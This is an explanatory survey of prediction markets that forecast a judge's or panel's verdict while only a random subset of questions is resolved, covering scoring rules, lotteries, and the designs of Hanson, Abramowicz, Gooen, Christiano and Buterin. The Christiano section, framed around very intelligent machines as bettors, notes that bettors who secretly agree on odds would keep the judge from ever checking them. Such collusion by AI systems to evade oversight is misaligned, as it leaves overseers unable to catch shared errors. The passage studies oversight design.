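# Prediction markets on what a careful deliberation would conclude, with only a random subset resolved

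## What is a market on the verdict of a deliberation, and why resolve only some questions?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a later outcome, so the price can be read as a forecast. The familiar ones concern public events such as elections, but a market can also concern the conclusion that a person or a panel would reach after studying a question carefully. In one version, forecasters bet on every question in a large set, the panel studies only a few questions chosen by lottery, and the organiser uses the prices as provisional answers to the rest. The panel studies only a few because careful study takes days, and most organisations that need it have far more questions than they have time to study.

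### From a price to a probability

Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, describe a contract that pays $1 if the authorities confirm avian flu in the United States before a set date, and nothing otherwise. If it sells for 20 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 30% expects to make 10 cents per contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% sells, which pushes the price down. The price settles where buying and selling balance, so it is a rough running consensus on how likely the event is. On October 16, 2004, a contract that paid $1 if John Kerry won the US presidential election cost 39 cents on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange that academics at the University of Iowa set up for teaching. Hahn and Tetlock (2006), in *Information Markets*, interpret that price as a 39% chance.

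These markets are no longer small. In *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, Radde (2026) counted $2.7 billion of trading on the 2026 US elections across the two exchanges, and $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections.

A forecasting tournament can elicit the same probabilities without trading. Each entrant states a probability, and the organiser scores it once the outcome is known. The results depend on the scoring formula, and the obvious one rewards exaggeration. Suppose the organiser pays each entrant 1 minus the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An entrant who believes the chance is 70% can expect 0.58 if she says 70%, but 0.70 if she says 100%.

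A proper scoring rule is a payment formula without this defect: stating one's true probability gives the highest expected payment. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if no other statement does equally well. The oldest example is the quadratic score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. Write r for the probability that the forecaster reports and y for the outcome (1 or 0). The score is

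S = 1 − (r − y)²

If the forecaster's real belief is q, a line of algebra gives her expected score:

E[S] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

She controls only the last term, which is zero when r equals q. If her belief is 70%, an honest report earns her 0.79 on average, a report of 90% earns 0.75, and a report of 100% earns 0.70. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the same rule as a penalty, (r − y)², which the forecaster tries to keep low. They note that two public forecasting sites use different proper rules: Good Judgment Open uses this one, and Metaculus uses a logarithmic one.

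### From an event to a verdict

All of this needs an outcome that somebody can look up afterwards. Chen and Pennock point out that many questions have none, such as how good a film is. The same is true of how good a scientific paper is.

A question like "Is this paper good?" is too vague to settle a bet, but people can bet on what a named judge will conclude after following a set procedure. For example, they can bet on the score a particular reviewer will give the paper after her usual review, because that score will be a plain fact once she has given it. The judge can be a person, a jury or any other procedure for careful deliberation, and the judge's conclusion is called the verdict. Hahn and Tetlock report an early proposal of this type by the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz, for markets to predict a cost-benefit analysis that a designated expert would carry out later.

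*Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (Gooen, 2018) gives the example of Samantha, who scores research papers from 1 to 10. People trust her because she is thorough, but she is slow and can review only a few papers. Forecasters therefore spend a month predicting the score she would give each of 100 papers. A lottery then picks 10 of the papers for Samantha to review, and the organiser pays the forecasters according to how well they predicted those 10 scores. For the other 90 papers, which she does not review, readers use the forecasts in place of her scores.

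The forecasters have to commit to their predictions before the draw, while every paper still has a one-in-ten chance of a review. If they knew in advance which ten would be reviewed, they would have no reason to read the other ninety.

A forecaster can spread her probability over the ten possible scores instead of giving a single number, and the quadratic rule can score this too. In the general form given by Hanson (2003) in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, with the simplest constants, she receives twice the probability she gave to the actual score, minus the sum of the squares of all her probabilities. Suppose she puts 50% on a 7, 30% on an 8 and 20% on a 6. The squares add up to 0.38, so she earns 0.62 if Samantha gives a 7, 0.22 for an 8 and 0.02 for a 6, and she loses 0.38 for any other score. The rest of this section uses a simpler contract that pays $1 if Samantha gives the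 paper a 7 or more.

### What sampling buys

Suppose Samantha has 400 hours. She can spend 4 hours on each of the 100 papers, or 40 hours on each of 10. Gooen thinks the second plan allows a depth of review that nobody would otherwise have time for. In 4 hours a reviewer can do little more than read a paper closely, but in 40 she can also rerun an analysis or write to the authors.

Whether the second plan is better depends on how accurately the forecasters score the 90 papers Samantha never sees. Suppose we treat her 40-hour score as the standard, and her 4-hour score misses it by one point on average. The first plan then has an average error of one point. Under the second plan, 10 papers have no error and 90 have the forecasters' error, so its average error is lower if the forecasters miss by less than about 1.1 points on average. They have to predict her 40-hour score roughly as well as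 she does after 4 hours. That is demanding but not absurd, since there are several of them and they may know the subject better than she does.

The sum also leaves out the forecasters' time. If five people each spend 10 minutes on every paper, that adds 83 hours, which somebody has to pay for. The scheme saves the judge's time, so it makes sense when the judge's time is scarcer than the forecasters'.

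### The lottery and the refund

To resolve a question is to obtain its verdict and pay the forecasters accordingly. The resolution rate, p, is the probability that a given question will be resolved, which is 10% in Samantha's case. The market also needs a rule for what happens to money staked on a paper that the lottery doesn't select.

The usual answer is a called-off bet, which the organiser refunds if its condition fails. *Handout for Phil 4300*, university class notes on betting and belief, explains that someone who bets on A given B wins if both are true, loses if B is true and A is false, and neither wins nor loses if B is false. Here B is "the lottery draws this paper" and A is "Samantha gives it a 7 or more". Suppose a trader buys the contract at 60 cents.

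| What happens | Trader's net result |
|---|---|
| Paper drawn, score 7 or more | gains 40 cents |
| Paper drawn, score below 7 | loses 60 cents |
| Paper not drawn | gets her 60 cents back |

If she thinks a 7 or more has a 70% chance, she expects to make 10 cents when the lottery draws the paper and nothing when it doesn't, which averages 1 cent. The refund cuts her expected profit to a tenth but doesn't change the price at which she would break even. The argument that rare resolution need not make anyone dishonest starts from this fact. A tournament can achieve the same effect by scoring forecasts only on the papers that are drawn.

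So far the draw has been random, meaning a lottery that ignores both the forecasts and the likely verdict. The alternative is targeted resolution, where someone chooses questions because of their price, volatility or stakes, or because somebody has challenged the forecast. Samantha might pick the ten forecasts she doubts most. In one respect, that is a better use of 400 hours than reviewing whatever a lottery selects, because she spends them on the forecasts most likely to be wrong.

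But when Samantha chooses the papers, forecasters can start to guess which ones she will pick and neglect the others. Her ten reviews also stop being a fair sample. If she chose the ten papers because they looked wrong, the error she finds is a poor guide to the forecasters' error on the other ninety. The average error on ten papers chosen by lottery is an unbiased estimate of that error, although it is imprecise after one batch and improves as batches accumulate.

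### Trading when hardly anyone is there

Elections attract many traders, but a hundred research papers will not, and some papers may interest only one or two knowledgeable people. A market is thin when it has so few traders or so little money that one trade can set the price. Even the big exchanges have thin markets. By Radde's figures, the 2028 presidential race had already attracted over $3.1 billion by early November 2026, while all the 2028 governors' races together had attracted $51,314.

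Hanson describes the extreme case, in which one person knows something about a question and everyone else knows that they know nothing. In an ordinary market this person can't find anyone to trade with, so the price never reflects what she knows.

An automated market maker solves this problem. It is a subsidised program that always quotes a price, so someone can trade even when there are no other traders. In Hanson's design, traders take turns using a single proper scoring rule. Anyone may replace the current probability with her own, and she then receives the difference between her number's score and the previous number's score, or pays it if the difference is negative. Suppose the program starts a paper at 50%, a trader moves it to 70%, and the organiser multiplies the quadratic score by $100. If the lottery draws the paper, the trader gains $16 if Samantha gives it a 7 or more and loses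 $24 otherwise. A trader who believes the probability is 70% therefore expects to gain an average of $4 on each such paper drawn.

Whoever wants the forecasts sponsors the market. Each trader in effect pays off the previous one, so the sponsor owes only the last trader and can lose at most $25 on a paper that starts at 50%. With ten papers resolved, the sponsor can lose at most $250 in total. Chen and Pennock report that a logarithmic version of this mechanism had become standard by 2010.

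### Truth, verdict and opinion

A price of 30 cents on "7 or more" is a forecast of what Samantha would conclude. It doesn't measure how good the paper is or what the traders think of it, and all three can differ widely. Suppose a paper based on a small survey has a correct main finding, and most of the traders would give it an 8. Samantha distrusts small surveys and nearly always marks them down. A trader who knows all this should sell the contract, however much she likes the paper.

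The newsletter column *Mantic Monday* defines a "rulescuck" as someone who was right about the world but lost a bet on a technicality in the resolution criteria. On an election market, this happens because of a flaw in how the criteria were drafted. In a market on the verdict of a deliberation, bettors always face this risk, because bets pay out on the verdict alone, even if it is wrong.

So the price reflects any steady bias in the judge, but not her random errors. If Samantha is harsher on some days than on others, forecasters can't tell on which day she will judge a paper, so the best they can do is predict her average verdict. In this respect, a good forecast could be closer to the truth than the verdict that settles it.

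A price reflects traders' beliefs about what the verdict will be, but it need not equal the average of those beliefs. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, asked when it does. In their simplest model, the two are equal if traders have log utility (a particular form of caution about risk) and richer and poorer traders hold similar beliefs. If beliefs vary with wealth, the price is an average that gives richer traders more weight. With other ordinary attitudes to risk and beliefs that were not too spread out, they found that the price was typically within one percentage point of the average belief.

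The exception is a market of people who don't mind risk and stake everything they have. At a price of 33 cents, a buyer's money covers twice as many contracts as a seller's, so the market balances only when there are two sellers for every buyer. Two thirds of the traders then think the chance is below 33%, even though the price is 33 cents. Wolfers and Zitzewitz treat this as an extreme case and give a milder real example. On the eve of the 2004 election, a contract on George W. Bush stood at $0.55, while polls found that 62% of the public thought Bush the likelier winner. Those numbers are consistent, because many people can think that one side is only slightly ahead.

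### Reflective approval

People sometimes want to know what they would endorse if they had adequate information and time to think, which is called their reflective approval. Nobody can observe it directly for more than a handful of questions, and perhaps not even for those. But a set procedure, such as a week with the evidence and the best arguments on each side, may come close, and forecasters can bet on its verdict. The price then estimates what the person would approve of on all the questions there was no time to think through. Gooen's list of things worth evaluating in this way ranges from research papers to important actions that AI systems might take. The procedure may fall short of real reflection, or the forecasters may misjudge its verdict, and paying them for accuracy addresses only the second problem.

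## Which designs have been proposed, and how does each choose what to resolve?

Gooen's lottery for Samantha's reviews is a recent version of an older idea. Since 1990, people in economics, law and software have proposed several schemes that rely on expensive verdicts but seldom obtain them. The schemes differ mainly in how they choose which questions to judge, but also in who pays and what happens to bets on unjudged questions.

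### Gambling a small stake into a large one

In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), the economist Robin Hanson proposed that scientists bet on disputed theories and that an official body settle the bets much later. His example is continental drift, which Alfred Wegener proposed in 1915 and geologists began to take seriously only in the 1960s. Wegener could have opened a market on his theory, to be judged by a body of geologists a century later, and offered a small bet at odds that implied a 20% chance he was right. Opponents who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or leave the market's estimate at 20%.

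Such a panel is expensive, and many questions attract too little money to pay for one. Hanson (1993) suggested gambling the money before any judging takes place. Suppose a sponsor sets aside $10,000 for a research prize. Once researchers have done their work, the sponsor stakes the $10,000 on a 1% chance of $1 million. If the gamble succeeds, a small part of the million pays for thorough judging; otherwise there is no prize and nothing to judge. A laboratory that competes for hundreds of these prizes bears little extra risk, because its wins and losses roughly average out.

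The same method works for bets. Suppose traders have staked $1,000 on a question, a panel costs $5,000, and the organiser wants the panel's fee to take no more than 10% of the money. The organiser gambles the $1,000 for a 2% chance of $50,000. If the gamble succeeds, the panel gets $5,000 and the traders who were right share the other $45,000. If it fails, every bet becomes worthless. With n for the money staked, j for the cost of the panel and f for the limit on its fee, the resolution rate is

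p = f × n / j

A question with twice as much money on it is therefore twice as likely to get a verdict. The traders also pay for the judging, at an average cost of f × n, or $100 here. One of Hanson's examples is satellite images, where someone could check what any single pixel shows by visiting that patch of land or sea, but nobody could visit every patch.

Hanson (1997), in *Double or Nothing Lawsuits*, applied the gamble to the law. If a neighbour's loud party does a woman $50 worth of harm, she won't sue, because suing might cost her $500. Under Hanson's scheme she can take her complaint to an official randomising office, which either voids it or doubles it, with equal chances. If she is willing to gamble ten times, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting a claim worth $51,200, which is worth taking to court. Otherwise she gets nothing, and the neighbour gets a record that protects him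 if she tries to sue again. Both know this in advance, so Hanson expects them to settle for nearly $50 before any gamble. The settlement works like a market price because it depends on what each thinks a court would decide.

Hanson's gamble also avoids the drop in expected profit that called-off bets cause. If the organiser resolves one question in 100, keeps the stakes on the other 99, and pays winners on the resolved question 100 times the usual payout, a forecaster expects the same profit as with full resolution but takes on more risk.

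The accused bears the risk too, and may not have $51,200. In *Double Or Nothing Lawsuits, Ten Years On*, Hanson added a rule that the plaintiff must declare a maximum claim, and let the accused put money into a pot that doubles along with the suit. He reported that the few reactions he had heard were mostly negative, since people didn't seem to want the law to discourage small harms.

His later version, *Lottery Lawsuits, For Small Harm Law*, requires both sides to deposit money. If someone scratches a car and the owner claims $100, each side deposits at least $100, and both deposits become lottery tickets with, say, a one in a thousand chance of winning. In 999 of 1,000 cases, both sides lose their deposits and the matter is closed. In the remaining case, each side has at least $100,000 in its account, and they can settle or go to trial. If the court finds the suit frivolous, the plaintiff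 owes the other side $100,000.

### Markets that forecast an official's decision

When a case depends on an unsettled point of state law, an American federal judge generally tries to predict how that state's highest court would rule. *Predictive Decisionmaking* (Abramowicz, 2006) treats this as one example of a wider strategy, in which people forecast later legal decisions instead of judging for themselves what is right.

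His 2008 book *Predictocracy* gives the forecasting to markets, and he explained the scheme in a series of blog posts, *Michael Abramowicz, Guest-Blogging* (2008). One possible use he mentions is immigration review. Suppose an agency has 5,000 applications to decide. It would proceed like this:

1. The agency opens a subsidised market on each application, in which traders forecast whether an official evaluator would approve it.
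2. The agency follows the forecast in every case.
3. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each case. If the number is above 0.10, it refunds all the bets.
4. For the 500 or so cases that remain, it picks an evaluator at random from a large pool. The evaluator hears detailed arguments and explains in detail what he or she would have decided.
5. That verdict settles the bets.

The evaluator's verdict comes too late to affect the applicant, so the market's decision stands even if the evaluator disagrees. Abramowicz sees this as an advantage, because an evaluator who can't change the result has less reason to bend a principle to get the result he wants. By contrast, readers use Samantha's own score for the ten papers she reviews.

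The scheme randomly selects both the cases to evaluate and the evaluator for each. Traders don't know which evaluator will get a case, so they forecast how likely a randomly chosen one is to admit the applicant. Suppose two thirds of the evaluators would admit a certain type of applicant. The price should settle near 67 cents for all applicants of that type, and the agency would admit them all. An eccentric verdict would cost some traders money but wouldn't harm any applicant. If the agency instead assigned each applicant to one evaluator, a third of them would be refused by bad luck.

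The lottery avoids nine tenths of the hearings, but somebody still has to study all 5,000 cases, and the subsidy has to pay enough to make that worthwhile. In *Book review* (2008), a blogger who liked many of the book's ideas was fairly sure that subsidies for markets on small-claims cases would cost much more than the courts do now. He could imagine the markets becoming affordable only if software made most of the decisions.

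Hanson argued in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* that if traders forecast what some future legislator will approve of, they will faithfully forecast the illusions of the voters whom that legislator wants to please. He prefers futarchy, in which a legislature defines a measure of national welfare and adopts any policy that markets predict would clearly raise it. Abramowicz answered that a legislature may define welfare badly, and that later evaluators may notice what the definition left out. Neither had data on which error is larger. Abramowicz conceded that it depends partly on how good the legislature and the evaluators are, and he recommended using forecasts of evaluators' judgments as advice within ordinary government.

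### Selling the claim before the draw

Abramowicz (2021) later designed a system in which forecasters buy claims instead of betting. The example in *Random Selection for Scaling Standards* is a climate law with a $1 trillion fund for people whom the law hurts much more than others. Coal miners are an obvious case, but a waiter at a diner where miners eat may also lose income, and no agency could carefully examine millions of such claims.

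Under his plan, claimants sell their claims to competing firms. The agency then draws perhaps 1,000 claims by lottery, and a tribunal with several members values each one. The firms that hold those claims divide the whole fund in proportion to the valuations, and the other claims pay nothing.

A firm therefore has to forecast how the tribunal would value every claim it buys. The arithmetic is simplest in a variant where the government pays the tribunal's valuation divided by the chance of selection. With 5 million claims, that chance is 1 in 5,000. If the tribunal would value a miner's claim at $20,000, the claim pays $100 million if the lottery selects it, so it is worth about $20,000 to a firm that holds many other claims. Competition should push the firm to offer most of that $20,000, while a frivolous claim would sell for almost nothing.

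The miner gets her money at once and bears none of the risk of the random draw. This allows a much lower resolution rate than in an earlier proposal by David Rosenberg and Steven Shavell, who wanted courts to try a random half of unsettled civil suits and double the damages. Under their proposal, a plaintiff whose case isn't drawn gets nothing.

Abramowicz acknowledges that the plan moves most of the judging to private firms and has drawbacks. An agency that turns someone down can give reasons, but a claimant who finds no buyer may never be told why. It may also be harder to prevent discrimination by firms than by a government.

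### Letting disagreement pay for the hearing

A lottery selects cases regardless of whether the bettors agree. In 2014, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a scheme in which the judge hears a case only when the bettors disagree by enough to pay for her time. He had very intelligent machines in mind as the bettors, but he explained the scheme using people.

Alice and Bob disagree about whether raising the minimum wage is a cost-effective way to fight poverty. Each wants to convince Judy, who knows less about it and has little time. So they bet attention points, each worth one minute of her time, on what she would conclude if she heard them out. Suppose she is willing to spend ten hours on the whole argument, so she gives them 300 points each.

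Alice writes a short summary of a study. She is willing to bet as if there were an 80% chance that Judy would accept the summary, and Bob as if there were a 40% chance. Judy would need 20 minutes to hear them both. Alice pays 40 points for a ticket that pays 50 if Judy accepts, and Bob pays 30 points for a ticket that pays 50 if she rejects. Judy collects 70 points and pays out 50 whatever she decides.

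| Judy's verdict | Alice | Bob | Judy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the summary | gains 10 | loses 30 | keeps 20 |
| Rejects the summary | loses 40 | gains 20 | keeps 20 |

The 20 points she keeps compensate her for her 20 minutes. At lower stakes, the gap would have earned her fewer than 20 points, so she would have raised the stakes before agreeing to listen.

Raising the stakes also discourages bluffing. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 75% chance that Judy would accept the summary, but says 40% to make her doubt it. At stakes of 1 point, he loses about a third of a point on average by bluffing, which he may gladly accept. At 50 points he loses 17.5, so he will probably move back to about 75%. Judy would earn only 2.5 points from the gap between 75% and 80% at those stakes, so she doesn't hear the case and assumes the chance is somewhere between the two figures.

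Stakes need a limit, because otherwise luck would decide who runs out of points. Christiano says the stake on each of N comparable claims should be at most 1/√N of the total pool. With 600 points and 100 claims, the limit is 60 points. If Judy could plausibly decide each claim either way, ordinary luck over 100 bets of that size shifts about 300 points, which is all that Alice started with.

Even so, the stakes on the 100 claims can add up to 6,000 points, or ten times as much time as Judy has. But the limit also keeps her from hearing some real disagreements. A 60-point stake justifies a 20-minute hearing only if the two sides are at least 33 percentage points apart. When they are closer, she has to rely on the odds unless she sets aside more time at the start.

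When Judy does hear a case, it may be too complex for her to follow in full. Alice and Bob can then bet on parts of it under the same rule. If Bob thinks Alice's summary is misleading, he offers his own, and they bet on which one Judy would find more helpful. Christiano's example is a dispute about the number of trees in North America. If one side lies about the total, the other can ask for separate figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico, then for the land east and west of the Mississippi, and so on, down to a single hill where the answer is easy to check.

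Both sides lose points to Judy whenever she holds a hearing, so they have a reason to consult an expert or do more research first. But the scheme has no check on errors that Alice and Bob share. If both are wrong in the same way, or have secretly agreed to quote the same odds, their odds match and Judy never holds a hearing. A lottery that sent some questions to a hearing at random would sometimes catch these cases.

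### A moderator who reads one post in ten thousand

Vitalik Buterin's *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* (2018) proposes a quick way to remove spam and scams from social media. A moderator called Doug may have time to inspect fewer than 0.01% of posts. Readers can bet at even odds on whether Doug would decide for or against any post, using ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Apps can hide or flag any post with more money against it than for it, without waiting for Doug.

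A day or two later, Doug inspects a small sample of posts, and the scheme refunds bets on the rest in full. If readers have bet 40 ether for a post and 30 against, the scheme matches 30 ether on each side, so each supporter risks only three quarters of his bet.

Buterin suggests giving every post the same chance of inspection, or making the chance proportional to the amount bet on the post. Suppose there are a million posts with $500,000 bet on them in total, and Doug can inspect 100. With equal chances, each post has a 1 in 10,000 chance of inspection. With proportional chances, a post with 50 cents on it has that same chance, but a post with $500 on it has a 10% chance, so Doug spends more of his time on posts that people care about or fight over.

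The bettors pay one another. Buterin explains that he can't add a subsidy for voting spam down, because a spammer could post spam and collect the reward by voting against it. But without a subsidy, a reader who bets against obvious spam earns nothing unless somebody bets for it. Buterin expects spammers to bet for their own posts to keep them visible for longer. He also accepts that spammers must sometimes succeed, since otherwise they would stop betting and nobody would have a reason to bet against them. Even a fully matched $1 bet on the right side has an expected profit of only a hundredth of a cent at a resolution rate of 0.01%.

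Programmers who replied to his post suggested using challenges instead of a random sample to choose which questions to judge. In one version, the first bettor deposits one token on "yes" or "no", and anyone can reverse the answer by depositing twice as much as the last person. Once a deposit exceeds 1,000 tokens, which takes ten doublings, a human judge decides the case for a fee of perhaps 100 tokens. If one side gives up earlier, the other takes its deposits without a verdict, so a side that runs out of money loses even if it is right.

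One programmer tried a version of Buterin's scheme on a Reddit forum for Ethereum traders, where a post disappeared if the market stayed against it for an hour. He expected the main problem to be that most bets against spam would go unopposed, so the bettors would pay transaction fees and win nothing.

Buterin would limit the scheme to posts that are clearly spam, scams or otherwise malicious. In more subjective cases, he argues, a forum's votes should reveal what its members think, and a forecast of the moderator's opinion can't do that. This is a good reason not to use such a market to rank jokes or political posts. The argument is weaker when an organisation wants a panel's considered judgment but can't ask for it every time. Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* describes a later design for that purpose, Deep Funding, in which participants predict how valuable expert judges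 would find open-source software projects.

### Reviewing what is doubtful or important

Gooen considered two alternatives to giving every paper the same 10% chance. One is targeted resolution, in which Samantha reviews the forecasts she doubts most. He compares this to a news editor skimming a long article and challenging particular passages. Because the judge chooses what to challenge, forecasters don't have to risk money to get a paper reviewed, as they do in the doubling scheme.

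His other alternative keeps the lottery but gives a paper a higher chance of review if a better forecast of its score would be more useful. Suppose a foundation will base grants on 20 of the 100 papers. Samantha could give those 20 a 30% chance each and the other 80 a 5% chance each, which still comes to 10 reviews on average. Forecasters would then have more reason to work on the 20 papers the foundation will use.

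Unlike targeted resolution, this version allows a fair check on the forecasters. Samantha knows each paper's chance of being picked, so she can estimate the average error over all 100 papers by counting the error on a paper with a 5% chance six times as heavily as the error on one with a 30% chance.

### Historians as judges

Universities, journals and funders reward researchers largely for prestige. In *How To Fund Prestige Science*, Hanson says he thinks current prestige is a poor guide to who deserves it. He would rather rely on the judgment of historians who look back on a paper after, say, 30 years.

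Each paper would have a small chance of being chosen by lottery. Several groups of historians would independently study each chosen paper and rank it against other papers of its time. They would consider how important its topic was, how new and true its claims were, and how much influence it had or could have had. The median of their rankings would be the verdict.

Traders could meanwhile buy and sell assets that pay according to the paper's rank if the lottery picks it. Journals and universities could use the prices when they decide what to publish and whom to hire. Science funders would pay for the historians and subsidise the trading. Traders needn't wait 30 years for their money, because they can sell their assets to someone else, as holders of 30-year bonds do.

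Hanson also wants a check on the historians. Each historian's work would have perhaps a one in three chance of being re-examined by other historians 30 years later, and markets would forecast how far the later group would agree. Institutions would use those forecasts to choose historians now. In *More Academic Prestige Futures*, he put the judging even later, a century or two from now.

He suggests a much cheaper first step: hire several teams of historians to rank randomly chosen scientific work from 30 to 300 years ago, and see how much the rankings vary between teams. If the teams disagree widely, even an excellent forecast of one team's verdict would be weak evidence of which papers deserved their prestige.

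### Four ways to choose

Each rule leaves a different kind of error unexamined, but an organiser can combine the rules. For example, Samantha could use eight of her ten reviews on challenged forecasts and two on papers drawn by lottery.

| Selection rule | What leads to a verdict | Who proposed it | Bets on unresolved questions | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | A random draw with equal chances | Abramowicz, Gooen, Hanson for science, Buterin | Usually refunded | Any particular error, if draws are rare |
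| Chance proportional to stakes | A random draw that favours questions with more money on them | Hanson in 1993, Buterin | Worthless in Hanson's version, refunded in Buterin's | Errors on questions that attract little money |
| Challenge | An objection from a bettor or the judge | Gooen, replies to Buterin | In the doubling version, the side that gives up loses its deposits | Errors that nobody notices or can afford to challenge |
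| Disagreement between bettors | A gap in the odds that pays for the judge's time | Christiano | No bet goes ahead, and the judge uses the odds | Errors that the bettors share |

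## Does random resolution keep honest forecasting the best strategy?

The way an organiser chooses which questions to resolve also determines whether forecasters do best by stating what they believe. They do if every question has the same chance of a verdict, however small. The proof is short, but it relies on assumptions that several of the selection rules above break.

### Why the resolution rate cancels out

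Take one of Samantha's papers, and let J be her verdict on whether it deserves a 7 or more: 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecaster believes that J will be 1 with probability q, and she reports a probability r. If the lottery draws the paper, she receives a proper score S(r, J); otherwise she receives nothing. Her expected payment is therefore

E[payment] = p × E[S(r, J) | resolved]

where p is the resolution rate and the vertical bar means "given that". Now suppose the lottery ignores the verdict. The papers it draws are then no more likely than the others to get a 7, so the condition makes no difference and the forecaster can use her ordinary belief q. With the quadratic score, her expected payment becomes

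E[payment] = p × [1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²]

The expression in brackets is what she would expect if Samantha reviewed every paper, and it is largest when r equals q. Multiplying it by a positive constant changes the curve's height but not the location of its peak, so honesty is the best strategy at any constant p above zero. The same holds for every other strictly proper rule, since its expected score also has a single peak at q.

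If a forecaster's belief is 70% and the chance of resolution, p, is 10%, an honest report earns 0.079 on average and a report of 90% earns 0.075. If p is 0.1%, the figures are 0.00079 and 0.00075. The honest report still earns more, but the difference is so small that she may not bother to research the paper, which is a separate problem from whether she reports honestly.

The proof needs four assumptions:

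- The choice of questions doesn't depend on what the verdict would be.
- It doesn't depend on what forecasters report.
- Forecasters trust the lottery and can't foresee its result.
- They value money linearly, so a 1% chance of $100 is worth exactly $1 to them.

Forecasters don't need to know p, but they respond to the lottery they expect, which may differ from the one the organiser promised. If they suspect that Samantha will quietly redraw whenever the lottery picks a friend's paper, they will treat p as zero for her friends' papers.

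The proof also covers only one forecast at a time. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that someone who trades repeatedly in a market may gain by first pushing the price the wrong way and then correcting it after others have followed. Random resolution doesn't create or remove this incentive, because it multiplies the expected gain from every trading plan by the same p.

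### What a price means when bets can be called off

Suppose a trader can buy the $1 contract on a yes verdict for c dollars, with the usual refund if the lottery doesn't draw the paper. Her expected profit is

E[profit] = p × (E[J | resolved] − c)

She therefore breaks even when c equals E[J | resolved], whatever the resolution rate. But that price is the chance of a yes given that Samantha reviews the paper, whereas people who use prices in place of reviews want E[J], the chance of a yes whether or not she reviews it. If R is 1 when she resolves the question and 0 when she doesn't, the gap between the two is

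E[J | resolved] − E[J] = Cov(J, R) / p

The covariance, Cov(J, R), is positive if papers with yes verdicts are more likely than others to be reviewed, negative if they are less likely, and zero if the choice of papers doesn't depend on the verdict.

Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta use this argument in *Deep Funding* for a market on how much of a software project is its developers' own work. If jurors evaluate a random subset of the projects, the price conditional on evaluation is also an unbiased forecast of the score they would give the rest. *Deep Funding* compares the traders to students who have to study every topic because any of them could be on the exam.

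### When the choice of questions follows the verdict

Suppose a judge faces 1,000 yes-or-no questions, half of them plain and half contested. She would answer yes to 90% of the plain questions and 30% of the contested ones. She thinks the contested questions deserve more of her time, so she resolves 10% of them and only 2% of the plain ones.

| Type of question | Number | Would get a yes | Resolved | Resolved as yes |
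|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 500 | 450 | 10 | 9 |
| Contested | 500 | 150 | 50 | 15 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60 | 24 |

A trader who can't tell the two types apart will price every question at 40 cents, because 24 of the 60 resolved questions get a yes. The true share of yes answers across all the questions is 60%. If she knew this and paid 60 cents, she would lose an average of 20 cents on every contract the judge resolved.

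No trader has lied, but the price is about 21 points too low on the 940 questions without a verdict, which are the ones that need a forecast. The organiser won't find this error by comparing prices with verdicts, because the resolved questions were priced at 40 cents and 40% of them got a yes, which looks like perfect calibration.

Resolving more questions doesn't help if the judge still favours the contested ones to the same degree. If she resolved all the contested questions and 20% of the plain ones, the price would still be 40 cents. Telling traders which questions are plain would help. They would then price those at 90 cents and the contested ones at 30 cents, and both prices would be right. So the judge's choice of questions biases prices only when it depends on something that traders don't know when they trade.

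Settlement filters court cases in a similar way. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, credit an influential article by Priest and Klein with the insight that some cases are more likely to settle than others, so the ones that reach judgment aren't a random sample of all disputes. They report that a large body of evidence confirms this. If people bet on whether plaintiffs would win in court, with refunds for cases that settle, the price would estimate how often plaintiffs win the cases that reach judgment, which could be a poor guide to the merits of the cases that settle.

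### When the choice of questions follows the price

A judge who wants to spend her time on uncertain questions might favour papers with a forecast near 50%. Suppose Samantha reviews 10% of those papers and 5% of the rest. A forecaster who believes a paper has a 70% chance of getting a 7 or more can compare two reports.

| Report | Expected score if reviewed | Chance of review | Expected payment |
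|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (honest) | 0.79 | 5% | 0.0395 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 10% | 0.075 |

The dishonest report earns almost twice as much. Under this rule, everyone does best by reporting 50%, whatever they believe. Even someone who is certain of a yes earns only 0.05 on average by saying so. The forecaster with a 70% belief would gain by reporting 50% even if the selection were much less biased. It is enough that reporting 50% makes a review about 6% more likely, for example by raising the chance from 5% to 5.3%.

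Forecasters seek reviews here because they earn something from each one. The organiser could subtract 1 from every score, so that a perfect forecast earns nothing and any other forecast costs money. With a constant resolution rate, this wouldn't change anyone's best report. Under Samantha's rule, it would make forecasters avoid reviews instead. Someone who believes the probability is 50% would expect to lose 0.025 by saying so, but only 0.013 by saying 60%, if 60% is far enough from 50% to get the lower review rate. Few forecasts would then be near 50%, even on papers where that was the right forecast.

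A trader in a market has less control over the chance of a review, because it depends on the final price. Suppose the price is 40%, she believes 70%, and the market maker pays $100 times the improvement in the quadratic score. If no one trades after her, she expects to make 45 cents by moving the price to 70% and 50 cents by stopping at 50%. But if she stops at 50%, anyone who agrees with her can profit by moving the price to 70%, which halves both the chance of a review and her expected profit. Stopping short is safest in a thin market, where she may well be the last to trade.

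Other rules push prices away from 50%. If Buterin's stake-weighted lottery from *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* were applied to the quadratic market maker, with the chance of a review proportional to the number of contracts traded, a lone trader would do best by moving the price a third further than honest forecasting would. If the price starts at 50% and she believes 65%, she moves it to 70%. Compared with stopping at 65%, she expects to earn about 11% less if there is a review, but a review is a third more likely, so her expected profit is about 19% higher.

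### Decision markets, where the price decides which bets pay

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in decision markets, which Hanson proposed in 1999 as a way to choose between options. Traders forecast how well each option would turn out, the organiser considers the prices and adopts one option, and bets on the others are cancelled.

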